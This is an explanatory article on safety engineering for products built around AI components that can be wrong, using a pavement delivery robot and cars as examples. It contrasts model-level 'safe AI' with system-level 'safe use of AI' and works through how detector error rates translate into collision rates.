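# Safe AI and safe use of AI: designing products around components that can be wrong

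## How safety engineers think about components, hazards and failure

Many products now contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars use such parts to find other road users, warehouse robots use them to recognise parcels, and companies build chatbots around a single very large one. All of these components are sometimes wrong, and how much harm follows depends on both the component and what the designers put around it. Safety engineers have worked for decades on what to put around components that can fail. Their discipline took shape after the Second World War in nuclear power, civil aviation, chemical plants and the American missile programmes, as the engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) recounts in her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*.

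Safety engineers' vocabulary is easiest to learn on one machine, such as a delivery robot that carries groceries along city pavements at walking pace, 1.2 metres per second. A camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street photographs. The detector outputs a list of people and their positions. Planning software uses the list to choose a path and speed, and the motors and brakes carry out the plan.

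### Harm, risk and hazard

Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, adapts this definition from an international standards guide. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, counts only injury to people, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) note in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. A robot that flattens a flower bed therefore causes harm only under the first definition.

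Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. No machine has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Setting that level is not a technical matter. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, asks who finds a risk acceptable and what else they must take into account. The grocery company benefits from the robot, while a blind pedestrian on the same pavement may get more risk than benefit.

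A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety*, which also uses a pavement delivery robot, gives the example of the robot going too fast while not recognising pedestrians. This is a hazard even if the pavement is empty and nobody gets hurt. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst-case environment. Engineers focus on hazards because they can control the robot's speed but not who steps out of a doorway.

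"Too fast" can be a number. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works one out for a warehouse robot, and the same sum serves on a pavement. The distance a robot needs is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between an image and the start of braking, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. With a speed of 1.2 m/s, a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If a parked van leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can rely on being clear, it is in a hazardous state, whether or not anyone is standing behind the van. At 1 m/s it needs 0.76 metres, and the hazard is gone.

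The detector, the planner and the brakes are components, and the robot is the system. The system boundary is a choice, since the robot is also a component of a delivery service that includes loading staff and customers. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, and a failure mode is one way of failing. The detector can miss a person, report a person who is not there, or put a real person in the wrong place. It helps to distinguish these failure modes because their effects differ. Reporting a person who is not there makes the robot stop unnecessarily, while missing a person lets it keep driving.

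A component or system fails when it does not meet its requirements under the conditions they assume. In an example from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, but nobody would say the brakes failed. Designers therefore state an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. For the robot, this might be paved footways, daylight, no snow and a speed of at most 1.2 m/s. Evidence that the robot is safe applies only to conditions like those its designers considered.

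### Reliability is a different property from safety

Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson has long argued that a machine made of reliable parts is not necessarily safe, and her standard example is a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. Kästner adds to the example a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerous. A tank with this valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer than a thick-walled tank without one.

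The thick wall has a parallel in the robot. Suppose the developers improve the detector until it misses a tenth as many people, and the company then doubles the robot's speed. Collisions might become rarer, but each one would carry four times the energy. Like the valve, a soft bumper that cuts the motors on contact, or a rule that the robot moves very slowly near people, would reduce the harm from a mediocre detector without correcting any of its mistakes.

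Reliability still matters, because a detector that errs less often gives accidents fewer chances to start. Commercial aviation relies largely on component reliability for safety. Engineers trace each hazard to components and give every component a reliability target. Leveson attributes part of the industry's success to designs that change little from one aircraft to the next, so engineers can apply what they learn from each accident to the following model. Learned components have no such history of gradual change. Leveson's general conclusion in *Engineering a Safer World* is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

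Accidents in which no part fails prove the "not sufficient" half more strongly than the tank does. Leveson's white paper describes one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that the software should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if anything in the plant went wrong. One day a signal reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as required, with little cooling water flowing. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere. The valve also worked correctly, so the tank example needs a correction, because a relief valve makes a vessel safe only if what comes out of it can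 go somewhere harmless.

The same thing can happen on the pavement. Someone steps out from behind the van, 0.6 metres ahead of the robot. The detector reports the person and the brakes come on after 0.25 seconds, by which time the robot has covered half the distance. The brakes then deliver their rated deceleration, and the robot hits the person at about 0.7 m/s. Every part met its specification, but nobody had written a requirement to slow down beside parked vans. A better score for the detector would not have supplied that requirement. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that, for AI in general, benchmark performance is a property of a component and does not on its own establish that a system is safe. Kästner goes further and holds that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, though not everyone in AI would accept this.

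### Fallbacks and safe states

Freezing the controls was a fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot or should not carry on as normal. It was a bad fallback because the frozen reactor was not in a safe state, meaning a condition that a system can reach and hold with acceptable risk. A nuclear plant can rely on shutting down, as Leveson observes, while an aircraft in flight often has nothing comparable. The robot is somewhere between, because standing still is safe enough at the edge of a pavement but not on a tram line. Stopping is therefore an adequate fallback only if the robot can also get off the tram line.

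A fail-safe design stops the task and enters a safe state. If the robot's camera fails, the robot pulls over, stops and waits for a technician. A fail-operational design keeps working, at a reduced level if necessary. The robot switches to a simple distance sensor and finishes the delivery at low speed. Writers use "fail-operational" inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues surveyed the automotive literature and found many publications that use these terms without defining them. They reserve "fail-operational" for full performance and would call the slow robot "fail-degraded". They cite the real-time systems researcher Hermann Kopetz, who counts even a minimal level of service as fail-operational.

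Their paper is firmer that a system is fail-safe or fail-operational only with respect to particular faults, which matters more than the label. For example, a robot may cope with a dead camera but be unable to handle a dirty one. The label also depends on which level of the system it describes. In their example, a car has electronic steering with two steering motors. A faulty motor stops applying force, which is fail-safe behaviour for the motor. If the other motor can supply all the steering force, the steering as a whole is fail-operational.

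Reliability and safety conflict again in the choice between the two designs. A robot that pulls over at every ambiguous image will rarely hurt anyone, but it will also complete very few grocery deliveries.

### What is different about a learned component

Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions assume a sufficient specification and a complete account of the technology's limits. That assumption is reasonable for a dead camera but not for the pedestrian detector.

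Nobody can fully specify what the detector should do. A programmer can specify that the brakes must engage within a certain number of milliseconds of a command, but no comparable rule can determine from an image's pixels whether they show a pedestrian, which is why developers train a network. They have an intention (find the people) and a large set of labelled examples, and Habli calls the gap between such intentions and any concrete specification "under-specificity". This gap makes the term "failure" hard to apply. If failure means not meeting requirements, a detector that overlooks a child in a dinosaur costume may not have failed in the strict sense, because no requirement mentioned costumes.

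Partial requirements are possible, and *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) shows their use and their limits. The paper tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator against the rule that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must be detected with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the video frames. In two runs the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, which the rule did not cover. The paper proposes a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". That is easy to check in a simulator, but checking it on a real pavement requires some independent knowledge of which objects are people, and the delivery robot has only its detector to identify them.

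The second difference is that a learned component's errors are often silent. A silent failure is a wrong output with no sign, such as a crash or error code, that it is wrong. When a camera cable breaks, the signal disappears and the software can react. But if the detector misses the only person on the pavement, it outputs the same empty list as it would for an empty pavement. Ordinary software can also fail silently, but for learned components this is the normal way to fail. The idea is older than machine learning; the dependability researcher Laprie sorted failures into "signaled" and "unsignaled". The term "fail-silent" means nearly the opposite of silent failure, since it describes a component that stops producing output when it fails.

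In Yang and Wang's tests, the detector was 99 percent reliable by their rule in 100 ordinary simulated scenes. It broke the rule in 31 of 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the system gave no internal indication of trouble in any of those 31. In one, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The delivery robot would travel 1.8 metres in that time, almost twice the distance it needs to stop. The 31 violations don't give a rate for real streets, because the researchers built those scenes to be difficult and also counted brief dips in confidence as violations. The network, YOLOv4, dates from 2020. A newer one would probably break the rule less often, but being newer would not by itself make it signal the errors that remained.

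The confidence score only sometimes provides the missing signal. It was high in the statue case, and scores tend to be least trustworthy when they are most needed. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) reports that the large vision and language models now going into robots are still poorly calibrated when conditions change, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right.

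Such a change in conditions is called distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a component receives in use differ from those in its training data. Suppose the photographs used to train the robot's detector all came from a sunny city in summer, and the company sends the robot to a northern town in November. People there wear long dark coats and carry umbrellas, and the sun is low at three in the afternoon. The detector gives worse results there, even though it processes images exactly as before and nothing in the robot has worn out or broken.

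Stating an operating domain does not solve this. The domain is a description in words ("paved footways, daylight, no snow"), and the November pavement fits it, but that doesn't mean the detector's training images cover that pavement. Coverage is hard even to define. As the National Academies explain, any two camera images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so there is no simple way to define how "close" a new image is to the old ones. They add that current methods have difficulty determining whether a given input is well covered. The robot can therefore be inside its operating domain but in conditions its detector can't handle reliably, with nothing in the detector's output to show it. Since the detector can't be counted on to trigger even an excellent fallback, the robot needs another safeguard, such as a separate check on the detector, a speed low enough that a miss does little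 damage, or a person watching.

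## Safe AI and safe use of AI

The grocery company has two ways to deal with a detector that misses people on a dark November pavement. It can improve the detector, for instance by adding winter photographs to the training data, until misses are rare enough to accept. Or it can assume the misses will continue and change the rest of the robot, such as by lowering its top speed, fitting a soft bumper or adding a separate distance sensor. Winther and Fredriksen's *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), a conference paper from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, takes its title from these two approaches.

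The aim of safe AI is to make the model itself behave acceptably, whatever surrounds it. The aim of safe use of AI is to build a system that stays acceptably safe even when its model is wrong. Most products need some of both, but the two aims require different work and often different people.

### What each aim involves

Work on the model includes training, robustness, alignment and interpretability. More varied training data should help the detector miss fewer people. Robustness research aims to keep outputs correct in worse conditions, such as fog, or when somebody deliberately alters the input. Alignment, a term used mostly for language models and other general-purpose systems, means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Interpretability gives some insight into how a model arrives at its outputs. It might reveal that a detector relies on bare legs to recognise pedestrians,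 which the developers could correct before it misses people in long trousers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) also counts tests for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, AI governance as AI safety research, but finds no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field.

Safe use covers the system's architecture, limits on where and how people may use it, and fallbacks. Architecture means which components the robot has and which of them can overrule which. Limits on use include the robot's operating domain and top speed.

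One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to ask whether a measure would still protect people if the company replaced its detector with a worse one. The speed limit would, but the winter photographs would not. Some measures fall in between. Training a detector so that its confidence scores match how often it is right is work on the model, but the scores reduce harm only if another part of the robot slows it down when they are low.

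It is hard for a narrow component to be safe "whatever surrounds it". A detector that misses one person in a thousand may be acceptable on a robot that has a bumper and moves at walking pace, but unacceptable on a car. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make the same point about a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Neither owner could work out which control to fit by assessing the robot's model alone.

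McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for the safety work that developers of general-purpose models do before anyone has chosen an application, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. They use "downstream" for safety engineering in a particular context. These terms overlap with safe AI and safe use of AI but are not equivalent to them. A filter on a chatbot's inputs is an upstream measure, though it leaves the model unchanged, and training a pedestrian detector for one particular car is downstream work on a model.

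### Winther and Fredriksen's argument

Winther and Fredriksen begin by arguing that AI is software, so AI that performs a safety function needs the assurance that industry demands of any safety-critical software. A safety function is meant to prevent harm, as emergency braking is, and assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the function will work. The manufacturer of a self-driving car would have to show that the car meets its safety target even if the target were only to do better than the human driver it replaces. An opponent could argue that this target should be enough, since nobody has verified the driver's judgement to software standards either.

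They next argue that such assurance is very hard to give for the most capable AI. Testing treats the model as a black box, without looking inside it, and they cite work from 1993 showing that tests alone cannot support the confidence that safety-critical software needs. Developers therefore have to know or control something about the model's inner workings, which limits what the AI can do. Developers can use only kinds of AI that they can verify, which at present rules out large neural networks. They can impose rules on what the model may learn, but it is hard to find all the necessary rules, and cautious ones will keep the model from learning as well as it could. Or they can check each output while the system runs and discard those that break a rule. This limits how capable the AI can be, because the checker also discards better outputs that break its rules.

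Winther and Fredriksen infer this loss of capability but do not measure it. Output checking is also an odd fit as a route to safe AI, since the check runs outside the model and is therefore part of the system around it. External safeguards limit the AI too. If a robot's safety depends on a speed limit, the company gains nothing from a planner that could drive faster. Winther and Fredriksen propose monitoring the state of the system instead of the model's outputs. Many systems change slowly enough that a safeguard can wait to see the effect of the AI's command and intervene at the last possible moment, which leaves the AI more freedom.

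A system other than the AI can keep people safe. Nuclear plants have trip systems that shut down the reactor, and railway signalling sets the signals to "stop" when it detects certain faults. Designers often build such a safety layer from basic conventional technology. If an AI component misbehaves in a plant that has one, the layer will probably stop the plant. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which they much prefer to a safety problem because the evidence for reliability can usually be less rigorous. The AI can then be any kind of black box and can even keep learning in operation, as in the two architectures they propose for adding AI to an existing control system.

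Turning a safety problem into a reliability problem works only under some conditions. Suppose a safety layer fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the old control system triggers it once a year, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If an erratic AI triggers it once a day, that becomes about once in 27 years. Designers therefore have to keep the AI's errors infrequent even when the layer catches nearly all of them. The AI must also be unable to interfere with the layer, which Winther and Fredriksen do ask designers to demonstrate. Stopping must be safe too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may cause a crash.

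### Their car example, on a motorway and in a city

Winther and Fredriksen illustrate the argument with a modern car that uses cameras and AI to model its surroundings. Several functions could use this model. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, "conflict avoidance" warns of cars in the driver's blind spot, lane assist keeps the car in its lane, and collision avoidance brakes before an impact. Winther and Fredriksen count only the last two as safety functions and propose building both without AI. For lane assist, sensors on the car would follow a signal from a cable under the road surface, much as simple robots follow a painted line. For collision avoidance, radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) would feed a few simple rules. The AI could then run the cruise control, where it makes driving smoother.

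On a motorway this division of labour is convincing. If the AI fails to recognise a lorry doing 80 km/h and the cruise control keeps the car at 110 km/h, the car closes on the lorry at 30 km/h. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 7 metres, plus a margin, to slow to the lorry's speed. Radar can measure the distance and closing speed without recognising the lorry, and a one-line rule can use them to decide when to brake. The passengers get an unpleasant jolt, which is the reliability problem the argument predicts.

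The blind-spot warning is a less convincing case. If the AI misses a motorcycle, a driver who has come to rely on the warnings may change lanes into it, and forward-facing radar would not help. Whether this function is safety-critical depends on the interaction between people and AI, which Winther and Fredriksen leave out of their paper.

The simple rules work less well for pedestrians on city streets. At 50 km/h, with the same delay and braking, the car needs about 17 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian one metre from the car's path steps off the kerb at walking pace when the car is 20 metres away. If the rule reacts only to objects in the path, the car does not respond until the pedestrian reaches it about 0.7 seconds later. By then the car is 10 metres away, and it hits the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h. The rule could instead react to anything within a metre of the path, but then the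 car would brake for lamp posts, parked vans and people waiting for a bus. A better rule would have to distinguish people who are about to cross from people who are not, which is the sort of task developers use AI for in the first place.

A lower speed removes some of the difficulty. At 30 km/h, the simple rule would stop the car about 7 metres short of the same pedestrian. The car would still hit the pedestrian if they stepped out 10 metres ahead of it, though the impact would be gentler.

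The cable has different weaknesses. A city would have to lay it under every street, and it would show where the lane is but not whether the lane is free. When a delivery van blocks the way, the car has to leave the cable to get past, and something else must decide where it can safely go. Cable and radar together would work well on a fenced track or for a slow shuttle on a fixed route. In an ordinary car in a city, they would help a human driver, who would still do the difficult part.

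Winther and Fredriksen call their example simplified and claim only that AI is unnecessary "in this case". They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that designers who cannot assure such an AI are "stuck". Their method works best where instruments can measure the danger directly, as with the distance to a lorry. The safety layer needs its own perception if the danger must first be recognised.

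### From perception to everything

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in dependable systems, accept that a safeguard may itself need AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they borrow Winther and Fredriksen's two terms and place systems on a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything".

Self-driving cars are near the perception end, since they contain a lot of traditional engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the AI in them as an untrusted black box and have other components check it while the car runs. Systems that engineers build with AI for one purpose, such as logistics, are a little further along. A definite purpose lets the engineers list the possible harms and work out how dependable the system has to be. They can then add enough layers of defence that no single failure causes an accident.

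The next kind of product is little more than a wrapper around an AI model, often a large language model that another company built for general use. People tend to expect the model itself to contain the safeguards. In the most extreme current systems, a general model with some instructions, and perhaps control of a computer, does programming, research or correspondence. Correct output for such work is hard to specify. The model's capabilities can also cause harm without any failure, as when it helps an attacker find weaknesses in software. Artificial general intelligence would be more extreme than any of these systems. Bloomfield and Rushby judged it remote in October 2025, but a year of rapid progress has made that judgment harder to defend.

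They observe that as the share of AI in a system grows, developers rely less on safe use and more on safe AI, which they consider the opposite of what is needed. Training can suppress a language model's harmful and useless outputs, but never completely, because there are a huge number of defects, each of them rare. They call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and want developers to stop trying and "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely". They ask policymakers to regulate the deployed system in its context, not just the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly where the risk is high.

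The case against relying on alignment alone is strong, because a product is not safe if its safety depends on training having removed every rare defect. The advice to stop pursuing alignment is harder to justify. In their two-page paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly assert that alignment is intractable rather than show it. They also describe reducing a model's errors by internal tuning as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. Imperfect alignment training could still make errors rarer, which is worthwhile given the arithmetic of the safety layer.

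A more serious difficulty is finding something to do the checking. Ordinary software can check some outputs that only AI could produce. It may take AI to find a good delivery schedule for 200 vans, but a short program can confirm that no van has to be in two places at once. For other tasks, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running several copies of the model on slightly different inputs, which can expose bias. Much of the remaining checking would need more AI, and they want these checkers to differ in design from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. A different design may not be enough because, as McDermid and colleagues warn, two models that learned from the same data will probably have similar limitations. Demonstrating that an AI checker is reliable is also safe AI work, though it may well be easier, since a component that only decides whether something solid is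 in the way has a simpler job than one that drives. Checking is hardest for general-purpose agents, whose outputs can be almost anything.

Safe AI research can also give engineers information about how models fail. McDermid and colleagues would like model developers to pass this information on, so that product engineers can work out the consequences for their own product. If a vision model does worse when conditions change, a carmaker would want to know whether French and German road signs differ enough to affect its performance. Putting systems engineering first is compatible with continuing this research, and stopping work on the models would leave engineers with less information.

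### Arguments that sound similar

Other writers have urged people to focus less on AI models and more on their uses, for reasons that have little to do with components that fail. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, did so in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), a newsletter piece published during the Paris AI summit that February. He compares "AI safety" to "laptop safety". People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, but in his view the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and the same is true of AI. He prefers the term "responsible AI".

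Ng concedes that some things are unsafe because of how people built them, such as an airplane with a large chance of an accident even when the pilot is attentive and skilled. The important distinction for him is between a general technology and its applications. In his statement to the US Senate's AI forum, the electric motor is a technology, and the blender or electric car that contains it is an application. A pedestrian detector fits this scheme poorly. Although it is a part rather than a finished product, a detector that misses people in low sun is dangerous in every vehicle that relies on it. Even laptops are not as neutral as Ng suggests, because a faulty battery can catch fire whatever the owner uses the machine for.

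His argument is mainly about which words to use and what to regulate. Winther and Fredriksen do not need it, because they claim only that "safe AI" is costly and hard to demonstrate, not that the idea is confused.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mostly about misuse, although its title sounds like a summary of the engineering view. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to lure the reader to a malicious web page. The email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. A model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link, so it could avoid helping fraudsters only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

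The delivery robot's problem differs in almost every respect. In a phishing attack, the model does its job correctly, and an attacker controls what information it gets. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the model is wrong, nobody wants the harm, and the designers control both the inputs and the machine around the model. They can add a sensor or lower the speed, and no adversary will remove these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difference. They think their argument applies to many other kinds of failure "though less strongly", and for accidents they mainly refer to others who have argued that one must look at the system and its context. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context, and they do not regard alignment as useless.

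Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, that other interventions should be on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. This does not quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that one usually cannot tell whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Both can be true of the pedestrian detector. Nobody can say whether its miss rate is acceptable without knowing the robot's speed, but retraining it on winter photographs may still be the best next step. Winther and Fredriksen could agree that improving the model is always one of several measures open to a designer, since they write that safe use of AI includes safe AI.

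### How wide "safety" has become

These writers also have different harms in mind, because "safety" covers far more in AI than it does in engineering. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes the engineers' definition of harm as its baseline and applies the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying", for example, once referred to repeated and deliberate aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague.

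Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened to include new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring software, damage to democracy and the loss of human control over a superintelligent system. It now also covers milder harm, such as anxiety or low mood after long use of a chatbot. They cite examples from research papers, governments and institutes, but do not count how usage changed over the years. A literature review of papers published up to November 2023 shows that the field was already varied by then. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, one of the two reviewers reports that they read 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a remarkable diversity of risks.

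Fearnley and Habli leave open whether the widening is good or bad overall. It has caused disputes about the field's purpose, and they warn that the word "safety" stops being useful if everything is a safety issue. But the widening also presses developers to specify which harms they have addressed when they argue that a product is safe.

Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to AI that controls physical systems, where a failure could seriously harm people or the environment. Their methods depend on a device detecting a dangerous state in time, such as a robot going too fast beside a parked van. A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it may never send a message that a check could reject, and switching it off could make that person feel worse.

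## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the supplier reports that the delivery robot's detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians. This figure, which engineers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of real pedestrians, counted image by image, that the detector reports. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians who are really there. Both are useful for comparing detectors, but neither gives the number of people the robot will hit in a year. To estimate that, the grocery company also needs to know how often people cross the robot's path, which misses matter, whether misses occur in consecutive images, how the rest of the robot responds to them and how badly a collision would hurt someone.

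### From an error rate to a harm rate

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked through this conversion for cars on German motorways. MTBF stands for "mean time between failures", and a failure here is a collision. For missed vehicles, their formula is in essence

*λ* = *λ*ₚ × *p*

where *λ* is the number of collisions per hour, *λ*ₚ the number of relevant misses per hour and *p* the share of driving time in which such a miss would cause a collision.

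The estimate of *p* came from drone recordings of motorway traffic. About 20 percent of the time, a car was behind a braking vehicle or closing on a slower one. In the other 80 percent, the detector could have missed the vehicle ahead without causing a crash.

The definition of *λ*ₚ includes only misses that change what the car does, for instance by making it treat the gap ahead as long enough when it is too short. Oboril and colleagues also counted only misses that could cause serious or fatal injuries. Human drivers on German motorways had one accident of that severity in roughly 130,000 hours of driving in 2019. A car with a target of one such accident in 100,000 hours could have at most one of these misses in 20,000 hours.

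They then tried the formula on an academic detector that uses lidar and has a recall of about 90 percent. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error and calculated a serious collision about every 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead would have given an interval of about 2.4 hours, almost six times as long. Neither number is a forecast for a real car, which would have more sensors, and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

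Ordinary scores also count all missed objects equally. A car needs to detect a pedestrian crossing in front of it, but can safely overlook a vehicle 50 metres behind that is driving away. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a safety score that weights each missed object by how soon the car might hit it and how severe the collision would be. When they applied it to the DeepAccident dataset, it identified dangerous errors that conventional scores such as precision and recall did not capture. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, such as counting the worst miss sixteen times as much as an ordinary one.

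The harm that can result when a detector misses a pedestrian depends heavily on the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. Gamerdinger and colleagues use a formula that other researchers fitted to records of pedestrian accidents. It gives an 80-year-old about a 29 percent chance of dying when hit at 50 km/h and about 6 percent at 30 km/h. For a 30-year-old, the chances are about 3 percent and less than half a percent.

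For this reason the National Academies recommend setting separate error targets for different scenarios, with much lower targets where the harm would be worse. Standard training instead minimises the average error, which often means more errors on rare cases, such as a child running out from behind a van, in exchange for fewer on common ones.

### Misses that come in runs

A single missed frame rarely hurts anyone, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose the robot's detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, and the robot hits someone only if the detector misses them in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If one miss means the detector also misses the next four frames, the chance is 1 percent. The table shows both cases and one in between, for a robot that meets 20 people an hour, counting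 one five-frame window per person.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of five in a row | Collisions per hour | One collision every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000000002 | 500 million hours |
| 50% | 0.0006 | 0.0125 | 80 hours |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 hours |

The detector has the same 99 percent recall in every row. No real detector matches the first row, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and whatever hid the person in one frame is usually still there in the next. The low sun in Yang and Wang's simulator made their detector miss a pedestrian 12 times in a row. In a driving simulation in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on how long the gaps in detection lasted than on how often the car detected the vehicle ahead. Even with a low detection rate, the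 car could avoid a crash if the gaps were short enough.

Engineers have long multiplied small probabilities together, and Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations use the tiny results to dismiss risks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf raises a more fundamental objection, that failure rates suit hardware, which wears out at random, but not software, which fails systematically. A detector that misses a child in a dinosaur costume will probably miss that child every time. This is a good reason to distrust the first row of the table, but rates still have meaning because what the robot meets is partly a matter of chance. One can ask how often it meets children in costumes, even if the outcome is then certain.

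In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked through the calculation for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They used the same type of lidar detector as Oboril and colleagues, running at ten frames a second, and it missed the car ahead in about 5 percent of frames. Its output went to a tracker, software that carries objects over from earlier frames. The tracker dropped an object only after nine consecutive misses, and in simulation a crash required at least five more misses. The detector therefore had to miss at least 14 frames in an approach that lasted at most 55. Assuming independent misses and allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimated the chance of this at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

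The researchers expressed the result as at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the upper limit is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 125 hours. Much of this figure comes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The calculation assumes a stopped car at every junction, and it counts any 14 misses as a crash even though the tracker would cope with many such patterns. Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from crowded scenes, for which the researchers had only 67 test images and so had to allow for a large sampling error.

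The calculation is optimistic about cars that look unusual, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it, and the tracker can't help. Suppose the detector keeps missing one stopped car in 1,000. It would cause a crash at one junction in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit, but its miss rate per frame would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

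### Per hour, per demand or per decision

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the National Academies committee. In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, he describes "a critical gap" between machine learning and safety-critical engineering. Machine-learning researchers may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of one in a billion.

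An accuracy of 97 percent is far from aviation's familiar target of 10⁻⁹, but the two numbers usually measure different things. The accuracy figure is normally per decision, such as per image. The aviation target is per flight hour and applies only to the worst failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European rules for certain vertical take-off aircraft allow a catastrophic failure at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and a minor one once in a thousand flight hours.

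Even a probability given "per flight hour" can depend on how long the flights are. The American guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses an "average probability per flight hour". MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines this as a failure's average probability per flight divided by the average length of a flight. Suppose a fault can occur only at landing, with a chance of one in 100 million per flight. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, it meets the 10⁻⁹ target exactly. On two-hour flights, its probability per flight hour is five times the target, although the risk at each landing is the same.

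Parts that act only when called on, such as a relief valve or an emergency brake, have failure targets set per demand. Engineers convert these to an hourly rate by multiplying by the number of demands per hour. This is why the safety layer in the previous section was adequate behind a steady control system but not behind an erratic AI, which calls on it more often.

A detector that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 3 percent are wrong, it makes 1,080 errors an hour, about a trillion times the aviation figure. That gap is much wider than Pappas's numbers suggest. But most of those errors harm nobody, and the target applies to the whole system, so the detector does not have to close the gap alone. The tracker, the speed limit and the bumper can each close part of it, as long as the same fog or low sun does not make several of them fail at once. It is also difficult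 to show by testing that the resulting rate is as low as one in a billion.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

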